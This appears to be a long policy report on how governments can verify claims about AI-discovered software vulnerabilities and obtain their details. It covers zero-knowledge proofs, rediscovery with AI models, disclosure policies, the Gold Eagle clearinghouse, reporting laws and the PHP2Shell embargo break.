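Google publicly used such a proof on 31 March 2026. It concerned a future attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems, rather than a bug in a program. Google's researchers had found a way for a quantum computer to break this cryptography with far fewer resources than previously estimated. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that they had engaged with the US government and wanted others to be able to verify the result without getting a "roadmap for bad actors". Earlier work of this kind had mostly used flaws that were already public, so this was probably the first serious test on a new attack.

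The secret was a pair of quantum circuits, roughly the equivalent of programs. For one of them, Babbush and colleagues proved that they had a circuit with a given SHA-256 fingerprint, that it needed at most 1,175 qubits (the units of a quantum computer's memory) and 17 million operations, and that it gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. The circuit performs one step that the full attack repeats 28 times. They used a published formula to calculate the resources needed for the full attack from those needed for this step.

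The number of tests comes from the same reasoning as the sample of 60. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass 9,024 random tests with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The probability had to be this small because the test inputs were derived from the circuit itself. Someone trying to cheat could have kept altering the circuit slightly to get new tests until a faulty version passed, but this would have taken around 2¹³⁰ attempts, far more than anyone could make.

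The simulated computer ran for billions of cycles, compared with 1.3 million steps for Heartbleed three years earlier. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer tools' progress, because Google's team wrote the program for this purpose and did not have to imitate a server. It still suggests that run length is becoming less of an obstacle than describing a realistic target.

On 17 April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof that passed Google's checks. The proof was for a better circuit than Google's, supposedly with none of the most resource-intensive operations. The mathematics was sound, but the program that tested the circuits had bugs, and a specially prepared circuit could make it miscount. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had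 published the code, and concluded that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems.

*Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost the Payy payment system about $1.9 million. Payy's own part of the proof was correct, but the proof software underneath it had a bug. An agency that received a proof about a PHP flaw would therefore also need someone to audit the proof software, and the patch might come out before the audit was finished.

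The secret did not last long either. Gidney (2026) reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published similarly efficient circuits about two months later, after reading the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, who helped write Google's paper, gives three reasons not to repeat the experiment. Announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals learn from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly.

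The first two reasons apply to software flaws as well, but the time scale is different. A secret that lasts two months helps little when the world needs years to replace its cryptography, but it would have covered most of the ten weeks PHP's maintainers needed for their fix. Even so, an agency that can arrange a blind demonstration will usually get better evidence that way, because the
 test runs on a real machine, and it costs less. A zero-knowledge proof makes more sense when many strangers need to check the claim or when the finder doesn't trust any host.

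### Finding the flaw again

An agency with its own access to a strong model can search for the flaw knowing only the product's name. If it finds the flaw, it has the full details without anyone having shared them. Finding it also shows, as Wiz's work on PHP did, that other people could find it, which makes a warning more urgent.

The agency first has to make sure it has found the same flaw. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tested AI agents on known flaws in browser components, and told them only the type of flaw and which files to review. Some of the agents triggered a different flaw. The researchers noticed because the input still caused a memory error in a fully patched version, which revealed two unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. An agency can't make this comparison before a patch exists, but it can send its finding to the maintainer, who only has to answer yes or no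 on whether it matches.

Governments have begun to build this ability, so far mostly by searching their own code. Asokan (2026), in *US National Cybersecurity Agency Using Anthropic’s Mythos For Bug Hunting*, cites a July 2026 Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was running Mythos on government code. Tarre (2026) reports in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* that the model had already found several vulnerabilities, but that no details had emerged about their number, their severity or the systems involved. Bronwen Aker of Black Hills Information Security complained that the public couldn't even tell whether the code came from the government or its suppliers.

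These searches can help CISA judge claims like the ones Anthropic made in April about browsers and operating systems, although they do not test those claims. CISA's staff can check the model's findings against systems they can inspect. If half of the "critical" findings in federal code turn out to be minor, CISA has a good reason to discount the model's next list of critical findings.

Britain has published more. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to search the government's public code for vulnerabilities. They reported 407 findings. The most serious could have let attackers bypass logins, expose data or run code remotely. One would have let an outsider run commands on a machine that helps build an important digital service. Some of the weaknesses were already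 known and had other protections around them. The teams fixed all the critical vulnerabilities and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. That excludes the cost of the staff, who did much of the work. One team passed each finding through six AI stages that challenged one another, and a person still checked every line. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can validate them.

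By December the total had reached 1,352 findings in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, after two pilots that the government calls Project Dromos. This figure probably includes the original 407. The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) revealed the number on 1 December, and the government confirmed it the same day. Chapman's *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (2026) reports that the government is spending another £24 million on the programme but has not broken the findings down by severity or department. The public therefore can't tell how many of the 1,352 were dangerous, and agencies have the same difficulty with Anthropic's total.

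### When the search finds nothing

An agency that searches for a claimed flaw and finds nothing has learned very little. Suppose it receives 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and its model finds a real flaw 30% of the time. The search will confirm 24 claims and leave 76 unconfirmed, of which 56, or 74%, are true. A failed search should therefore lower the agency's confidence in a claim only from 80% to 74%. Repeating the search helps less than running independent searches would, because the same model with the same instructions tends to miss the same things.

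For example, earlier AI searches of PHP's code had not found the attack that Calif reported in August. An agency that had told a model to look for flaws in PHP, without Calif's lead from 2004, could easily have found nothing and concluded that the claim was false.

The British government's own code may offer another test. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported in November that one researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws in it, months after the government began its searches. This shows that a large search can leave many flaws unfound, though it doesn't prove that the government's teams missed these ones, because the researcher may have looked at different repositories.

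Agencies can also lose access to the models. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US government banned exports of Anthropic's most powerful models, which locked out all users outside the United States. It lifted the ban in July. A British agency that relied on Mythos to check claims about Mythos would have had to stop for several weeks. The British trial suggests that losing access matters less than it seems, since many models scanned code about equally well when people gave them well-defined tasks.

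### Which claims each method reaches

In the table below, "estimated" means the agency gets a range for the whole collection, and "bounded" means it gets a minimum or maximum for one flaw. The last row assumes that the search succeeds and the agency builds a working exploit.

| Method | The flaw exists | Someone can exploit it | Severity | Number of systems affected | An AI found it, before any attacker | There are many more |
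|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | No | No | No | No | Only the date of the report | No |
| Commit, then sample | Estimated | Estimated, if staff test exploits | Estimated | No | Only the dates of the reports | Estimated |
| Blind demonstration | Confirmed | Bounded | Bounded | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Confirmed, if the proof software is sound | Bounded, if the statement covers an attack | Bounded | No | No | No |
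| Rediscovery | Confirmed | Confirmed | Bounded | Bounded, once the agency knows the versions and settings | Only that an AI can find it | Weak evidence |

None of the methods can count the affected systems or show that no attacker got there first.

An agency can combine sampling with blind demonstrations. It would pick 60 fingerprints at random, and the developer would demonstrate the matching flaws on the agency's machines instead of opening the reports. If 54 demonstrations succeeded, the agency could estimate that the developer could exploit 80% to 95% of the collection, without receiving the details of any flaw. This would be expensive, and the developer would need working exploits for most of its findings. For a collection like Anthropic's, it would make more sense to ask for a crash in each case and reserve the full test for flaws that the developer says it can exploit.

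## Getting the details through disclosure channels

An agency usually gets the technical details of an unpatched flaw because a person or company chooses to share them. Whoever shares them normally has no legal duty to do so and can attach conditions, such as secrecy. The main exceptions are a European law on flaws that attackers already exploit and a Chinese rule that covers many more flaws.

### Reports to maintainers and coordinators

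A finder who follows coordinated disclosure tells the maintainer first, and the maintainer has a large say in who else learns about the flaw before it is fixed. *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (PHP Foundation, 2026) calls a private report "a head start" and tells maintainers that they decide what happens next. Governments have no automatic place in this process, so if neither side contacts an agency, it learns about the flaw when the public does.

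Some finders go to a coordination centre, typically because the maintainer doesn't answer or because the flaw affects many companies' products. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research organisation that the US government funds. It connects finders with the affected companies through a web platform called VINCE. In the European Union, national response teams do this job. A coordinator has to understand a flaw to work out whose products contain it, so it often receives the full report. A public body can therefore get the details without any special powers, but only in the cases that finders bring to it.

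In an April 2026 message on Openwall (2026), which hosts mailing lists for open-source security teams, coordinators who worked with embargoes of up to 90 days wrote that the growing number of reports was causing more accidental leaks before fixes were ready. They also wrote that developers were using public AI services to help with reports that were still secret. They saw an advantage in making reports public on arrival, because more people could then help. Such a policy would give agencies the details immediately, but it would also give them to attackers.

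### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI's disclosure policy, introduced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), leaves timelines open-ended by default. It also allows OpenAI to share details with third parties without the consent of the vendor or maintainer. An agency could therefore ask OpenAI for the details of a flaw in someone else's software, and the policy would not stop OpenAI from providing them.

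The plan that OpenAI proposed in October 2026, after the PHP case, gives maintainers more control. Zorz describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use frontier AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example, and a security company might write filters that block the attack.
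3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

Early access depends on an organisation's protective role, how much time it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision. Each recipient gets only what its job requires, which can range from the traces an attack leaves in network logs to a working proof of concept. An agency searching government servers for past attacks might receive only the traces, which would help with the search but would not be enough to check how severe the flaw is.

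OpenAI wants the same criteria to apply to comparable organisations. If PHP's small team of volunteer maintainers informs CISA, agencies in dozens of other countries could reasonably ask to be informed too, and the maintainers would have to judge which of those governments can keep the details secret.

The plan also conflicts with the older policy, which lets OpenAI share details without a maintainer's consent. The plan leaves that decision to the maintainer. OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for comments on the plan, so an agency can't yet be sure which rule would apply in a dispute.

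### Anthropic's deadlines

Anthropic's policy has fixed deadlines, after which it aims to share the details even if there is no patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives these periods for flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027:

| Type of flaw | Deadline | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 30 days | 14 days |
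| All others | 45 days | 14 days |
| Any flaw that attackers are exploiting | 7 days | 7 days |

Earlier reports have a 90-day deadline. If a patch comes out before the deadline, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give operators time to install it.

Oracle would have met the new deadlines for the Java flaw, since it released a patch 24 days after Calif reported the problem. But PHP's maintainers needed 71 days to fix their flaws, and Anthropic would normally allow only 44 for a critical flaw, including an extension. Anthropic can set a later date when a fix is exceptionally complex, and PHP's would probably have qualified.

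Anthropic's policy doesn't name any government recipient. The clearest way for a public body to get the details is through the policy's rule for unresponsive maintainers. If a maintainer hasn't responded within 15 days, Anthropic aims to report the flaw to an outside coordinator, which could be CERT/CC. For a critical flaw, the coordinator would then have about 15 days before Anthropic published the details.

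An agency can't rely on these dates, because Anthropic describes them as aims. In June 2026 VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and another 168 that would reach it within a month. Anthropic may have had good reason to wait, since publishing an unfixed flaw can put users at risk. But maintainers have less reason to fix flaws quickly if they see deadlines pass without consequences.

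Many flaws have not reached the first step. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the findings from Anthropic's scans, and Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 reports through that review process. Duplicates and flaws that others had already reported explain part of the gap of about 4,100. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the rest are real bugs it hasn't reported because of limited capacity. Anthropic and the firms it hired have the details of these bugs, but the maintainers may not know about them.

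The companies in Project Glasswing, which use Mythos to search their own and other software, also hold details. At first they had to keep their findings within the programme, but Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026. According to Quartz (2026), partners may now share findings at their own discretion with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public if they follow responsible disclosure standards. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* also lists government agencies among the permitted recipients.

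Before this change, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to object to contracts that stop companies from warning others. Financial regulators had also privately pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The new terms remove a contractual obstacle, but they don't require any partner to tell an agency anything.

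### How governments learned of the Java flaw

Calif reported the Java flaw to Oracle on 24 October 2026. TechSpot reports that Calif then worked with government agencies through the Five Eyes alliance, while Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft helped coordinate fixes. The agencies therefore had at most 24 days' notice before the patch came out on 17 November.

CISA seems to have used the time before the patch to prepare its advice. Its alert came out on the evening of the patch's release and already covered temporary measures and the copies of Java hidden inside other products. However, Oracle or Calif could have supplied much of that advice.

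This channel reached five governments. Other countries, including all the members of the European Union, run the same Java software. Oracle or Calif may have told some of them separately, but agencies outside the alliance had no right to the same notice.

The channel also includes intelligence services. In Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the national cyber security centre is part of the signals intelligence agency, which also breaks into foreign computers. The United States separates the two jobs, with CISA in the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the Defense Department. A finder who shares a flaw through the Five Eyes is therefore giving it to organisations that might want to exploit it.

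### Gold Eagle

The United States has also created a public route, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities called Gold Eagle. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, required the government to set it up with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House launched it on 14 July.

Under the order, the clearinghouse should coordinate searches so that organisations don't all scan the same code. It should also find and validate vulnerabilities, and help prioritise and distribute patches. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a CISA fact sheet from August that describes Gold Eagle as software that takes in AI-generated reports on a large scale, validates them and removes duplicates.

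Reports arrive through VINCE, and Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that anyone can submit one. The Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank the reports before passing them to CERT/CC for possible coordinated disclosure.

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the programme has no mandatory reporting, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate fixes rather than order them. SC Media expected Anthropic to participate.

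The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about threats, including vulnerabilities, with the government. A senior official told The Record that the law makes Gold Eagle possible. But K&L Gates warned in July that Congress had authorised the core protections only until 30 September 2026. They had already lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. A company that expects another lapse has a reason to withhold its findings.

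#### The doubts and the government's case

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size. If each report took one working day to check, one specialist would need about 23 years to get through the 5,087 that Anthropic had sent to maintainers by November. AI can shorten this work considerably, but Gold Eagle is also meant to receive reports from many other sources.

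Experts also doubt that the government needs to validate reports. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that this concern was "probably a bit outdated" because companies had become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. The November reports to curl's maintainers only partly support this, since nearly all described real problems but few described vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse could still save maintainers a lot of work by checking severity as well as whether a bug exists.

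Others think Gold Eagle addresses the wrong problem. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that security teams already had more repairs than they could finish. Better-sorted reports would not give them more time. Luta Security compares a disclosure programme without the internal capacity to process reports to "an organism without a digestive system".

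Critics also object to the Treasury supervising the clearinghouse, a role it has partly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Moussouris says researchers and maintainers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA and have no such relationship with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, which already had this role by law. The clearinghouse's critics have interests of their own. Moussouris's firm, Luta Security, advises organisations on disclosure, and Chainguard has launched Athena, one of several private coordination projects.

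The government has a view of the threats that no private project has. Intelligence and police agencies know which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting, so they could tell maintainers which flaws to fix first. They could also tell operators how to protect industrial machines that can't be patched. Lorenc called this kind of warning "a really important role for the government". A supporter quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* expects the clearinghouse to "level the playing field" by passing on what AI systems discover. It can do so only if the companies that hold the findings contribute them. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, told the same outlet that getting those contributions could be one of the clearinghouse's biggest challenges.

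#### What it has done so far

When the White House launched Gold Eagle, it said the clearinghouse was already receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive found that the government had explained very little about how Gold Eagle worked and that its value was still unclear. By early September, the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department were managing it together, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley.

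The PHP flaws should have been an ideal case for a national clearinghouse. Zorz reports that OpenAI and its partners brought in CISA, two White House bodies (the Super Intelligence Force and the National Cyber Director's office) and partners in other countries. That list includes two of Gold Eagle's members but not Gold Eagle itself. Personal contacts with the right offices still seem to matter more than the official channel, at least for companies as well connected as OpenAI.

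### What the law requires

The European Union and China both require some companies to report flaws. The United States has no general law requiring this. Its 2022 law on reporting by critical infrastructure operators covers cyber incidents and ransom payments, not newly found flaws.

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Rules on vulnerabilities in network products | None |
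| In force since | 11 September 2026 | 1 September 2021 | |
| Who must report | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Providers of network products, including software | Nobody, in general |
| Which flaws | Only those that attackers are exploiting | All flaws in their products | |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours | |
| Recipient | A national response team and ENISA | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Gold Eagle or CISA, voluntarily |

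#### The European rule

A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The notification gives general information about the product, the flaw, how attackers use it and the available countermeasures. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, the manufacturer must send a final report describing the flaw, its severity and its impact. All three go through one platform to ENISA and the response team of the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base. That team normally informs its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but it can delay this if spreading the information would be too risky.

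These duties don't cover flaws that nobody has exploited. The act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. An exploit that researchers build and test in good faith doesn't count. Anyone may report other flaws voluntarily.

The duty also falls on the manufacturer, not the finder. The act doesn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to tell an agency about a flaw they find in another company's product, however severe.

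The act would therefore have given agencies little help with the main cases of 2026. Almost all of the vulnerabilities in the Mythos announcement were secret flaws with no known attacks. There was no public evidence of a successful attack on Java when Oracle released the patch, so no publicly known event would have triggered the duty. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on PHP before the patch, but it probably doesn't meet the definition unless it succeeded. PHP is also an open-source project, and the act places lighter duties on non-profits that support such projects than on commercial manufacturers.

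Even when the duty applies, an agency may not get enough to verify a claim. The early warning can be little more than a notice that a problem exists. The second notification contains general information, roughly what an agency would get in a private summary. Manufacturers don't have to include a working exploit in any of the three reports. They do have to report attacks, and a reported attack is strong evidence that someone can exploit the flaw.

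#### The Chinese rule

China's rule covers the cases that the European one leaves out. A company must report a flaw in its own product within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it or written a patch. The report must include the affected versions, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could cause. The rules also ban sharing information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

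The government has put pressure on companies that report vulnerabilities to others first. In November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used Java component, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the component. Chinese media reported the following month that the ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

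A Chinese agency can therefore expect details that CISA or ENISA would have to ask for, and it can begin testing while the maintainer is still working on a patch. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry also shares reports with organisations connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. They could not show from public evidence which flaws the service had then used.

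### Should governments get more?

An agency with the full details can test a claim itself and start protecting critical systems before the patch is released. It can look for vulnerable settings in hospitals, power companies and its own government's networks, decide which systems to protect first, and search old logs to find earlier victims.

In the PHP case, an agency that had the full report in August would have had up to ten weeks to do this. By 20 October it could have listed the government servers with the most dangerous set-up and had a tested way to protect them. Most operators had less than a day between the public warning and the patch.

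A detailed report is of little use to an agency without staff to test it, and CISA had already shrunk considerably by April. OpenAI has also raised the more controversial question of whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to get back into systems they own or manage but can no longer log in to, and patch them from inside. An agency would need a working exploit to do this.

#### The risk of leaks

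Every additional recipient might lose the details or pass them on. If each has an independent probability p of leaking, the probability of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the risk is about 5% with five recipients, 39% with 50, and 63% with 100. Nobody knows the real value of p, and it must vary a lot between organisations. The calculation mainly shows that a leak can be likely in a large group even when each recipient is fairly reliable.

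Details of software flaws that Microsoft shared with its partners may have leaked in 2025. Microsoft tells security companies in its partner programme about flaws early so that they can prepare defences before the patch. In May, a researcher at a hacking contest demonstrated a way into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft told its partners about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The first known attempts to exploit them also came on 7 July, the day before the patch. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked the details to Chinese hackers.

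The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak, because the attackers could have found the flaws themselves. Even so, Microsoft confirmed in August 2025 that it had stopped sending proof-of-concept code to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. These companies would instead get a written description when the patch came out. Microsoft had more direct evidence in 2012, when it expelled a Chinese company from the same programme for breaking its secrecy agreement.

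Government agencies are recipients too, and hackers have broken into them. CISA took two of its systems offline in early 2024 after attackers got in through flaws in products from Ivanti, a software company. A central collection of flaws would attract hackers even more. Moussouris called VINCE's growing store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", and SC Media reported at Gold Eagle's launch that the administration hadn't specified how it would protect sensitive data. In October 2023, while the EU was drafting its act, more than 50 security specialists warned in an open letter that early reporting would create a store of unpatched flaws that hackers could steal and governments could misuse.

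The risk that agencies will leak details is a good argument against sending full reports to every agency that asks, but a weaker one against informing governments at all, because companies and researchers leak too. In the PHP case, the finder itself published a video by mistake. An agency could also accept a blind demonstration on a machine in a neutral laboratory, which would show that an attack works without giving the agency a method it could leak.

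#### The risk of espionage

The other objection is that a government might use a flaw instead of helping to fix it. The NSA and its counterparts break into foreign computers, which requires flaws that the maintainers haven't patched. According to Steptoe, the members of Gold Eagle include the directors of the NSA and CISA and the defense secretary.

The US government's answer is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different parts of the government. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. It works as follows:

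1. An agency that has found or acquired a flaw submits it if the flaw is new and not publicly known.
2. The NSA, which acts as the secretariat, notifies the other agencies, normally within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object to the recommendation to disclose or keep it.
4. A review board with members from about ten departments and agencies decides. They include the Treasury, the Commerce Department and Homeland Security, as well as the Defense Department and the CIA.
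5. If the board decides to disclose, the government tells the maintainer, within seven business days where possible. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how valuable it is for intelligence or police work. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw.

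This gives defenders a say, but outsiders can hardly check how much influence they have. The charter is government policy, not law, so a president can change it. It also lets agreements with foreign governments or private companies restrict what the United States discloses. If a supplier sells the government an exploit on condition that it stays secret, the board may not be free to release it.

The process also does little for a flaw that a company has reported to an agency during an embargo. The charter excludes flaws that come from security research and that someone already intends to disclose in a timely fashion. This makes sense because the maintainer already knows about the flaw, but it means the board doesn't consider whether an intelligence agency may use it in the weeks before the patch. For Java that period was 24 days at most. After the patch, an agency or anyone else could still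 attack operators who had not installed the update.

The harm a government can do therefore depends heavily on whether the maintainer knows about the flaw. An agency can't stop a maintainer who knows from fixing it, however valuable the flaw is for espionage, but if only the government receives the details, it can keep them secret for years. The thousands of confirmed findings that Anthropic hasn't yet reported carry more of this risk than the Java flaw did. An AI developer can reduce the risk by informing the maintainer before or at the same time as the government and by setting a publication date. OpenAI's plan follows this order but has no fixed deadline.

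The NSA's best-known failure shows what can happen when an agency doesn't tell a vendor about a flaw. According to The Washington Post, the NSA used a flaw in Windows for more than five years without telling Microsoft, even though an earlier version of the equities process had existed since 2010. After someone stole its exploit, called EternalBlue, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit the following month. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

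The US government has published limited figures on the current version of the process. It reported disclosing 39 flaws through it in 2023. Ten of them had been through the process in an earlier year, which probably means the government had at first decided to keep them secret. It did not publish how many it was still keeping secret.

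## Warning the public before verification is complete

Even an agency with good contacts may have to warn the public before anyone has finished checking a claim. In October 2026, many agencies had less than a day to decide what to say because the secrecy around two critical PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, ended before the fix was ready.

### How the secret got out

PHP's maintainers had planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October. They needed secrecy until then because the PHP project publishes only source code, and most operators install versions packaged by others, such as the Linux distributors Debian and Red Hat. These distributors received the fix early so that their users could update as soon as the flaws became public (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, said that close to 100 vendors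 were working to the same date (quoted in Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*).

The main events were as follows, with times in UTC:

- 16 October: The White House learned of the flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). One of the original researchers told the security firm Chainguard that something was coming in PHP.
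- 17 October: Someone tried to exploit the flaws on a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers. Amazon could not tell how they had learned of the flaws.
- 19 October: Rumours began to appear on social media, Greig reports.
- 20 October, about 15:00: The two CVE numbers began to circulate online, according to the PHP Foundation. One person who posted them on the forum Hacker News didn't know about the embargo and later apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* notes that several other people also leaked information.
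- 20 October, later: PHP announced that it would release the fix at 14:00 the next day, a day early. Calif's accidental video kept spreading after Calif deleted it. The PHP Foundation found no working exploit among those in circulation.
- 20 October, 20:33 (probably Brussels time, so 18:33 UTC): CERT-EU published its warning. The advisory's version history gives 21 October instead, but it was in any case written before the fix came out.
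- 21 October, 07:41: Chainguard broke the embargo by publishing packaged versions of PHP that contained the fix.
- 21 October, 13:30 or 13:40: PHP released the fix. Rijo (2026), in *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*, gives the earlier time. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) takes the later one from a joint statement by European bodies.

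Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, gave three reasons for releasing early. Chainguard had found the flaw itself in one night with a basic prompt to an AI model, a lot about the coming fix was already public, and other firms had confirmed exploits "in the wild". Adermann calls the last claim false and says those firms had reported only probing and attempts to exploit the flaws. The PHP Foundation's checks support Adermann. Barnes adds that someone is always probing, so if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could survive.

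Lorenc's first reason is better, because if Chainguard could find the flaw overnight after a hint about PHP, an attacker who had heard the rumours might have done the same. But the early release let attackers study the fixed program almost six hours before most users could install it. No public evidence shows that anyone used this head start successfully.

### What the agencies knew when they acted

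Some governments had time to prepare. The White House had five days' notice. The British prime minister's office said on 22 October that experts were working with OpenAI and had already looked for exposed government systems, ABC News reports. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, has mentioned a "planning process before the release of the patch". None of these governments has said how much technical detail it had.

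The public warnings show what each agency was willing to cite:

| Agency | When | Stated basis | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-EU | Before the fix | PHP's notice and two social media posts | Prepare to patch, and consider isolating systems that can't be patched |
| CERT-FR (France's government response team) | 21 October, before the fix | PHP's notice | Isolate machines with PHP versions that no longer get updates |
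| CISA | 21 October, after the fix | The fix | Patch immediately |
| NSA and FBI | 21 October | The flaws' potential for remote code execution | Patch, or take systems offline |

CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans PHP* (2026) also offered temporary defences and warned that one of them helped against only one of the two flaws. PHP's notice did not contain enough information to work that out, so CERT-FR must have had another source, public or private.

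The European Commission, ENISA, CERT-EU, Europol and the EU's national response teams issued their joint warning after the fix came out. Greig reports that CISA's updated advisory links to guidance from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. By then, any agency could examine the fix and read what the finders had published.

Greig reports that hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October. The Dutch cyber agency disconnected its own site, and the operators of Wikipedia and the Internet Archive took systems down, according to AsiaOne. Reuters' *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026) reports that the French, Danish and Finnish governments also took systems down. In Japan, banks and airlines suspended services.

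Most reports give only the day these sites went offline, so it is hard to tell which did so before the fix. At least some did. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that many sites chose to go offline in anticipation of the fix. Others may have disconnected afterwards while they waited for a packaged version or tested it. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day trying to find out whether they ran PHP.

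### Did attacks follow?

Attackers started trying to exploit the vulnerability almost immediately, but no success was confirmed for days. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by early the next day.

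Several reports made these attempts sound more successful than they were. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes attempted exploitation, despite its headline. Amazon wrote that attackers were "broadly" exploiting the flaws, but also that it didn't know whether the attempts it had seen would have worked on real websites. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported that someone had published a working exploit that week, which conflicts with the PHP Foundation's findings. The security firms Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each announced a successful attack and then retracted the claim.

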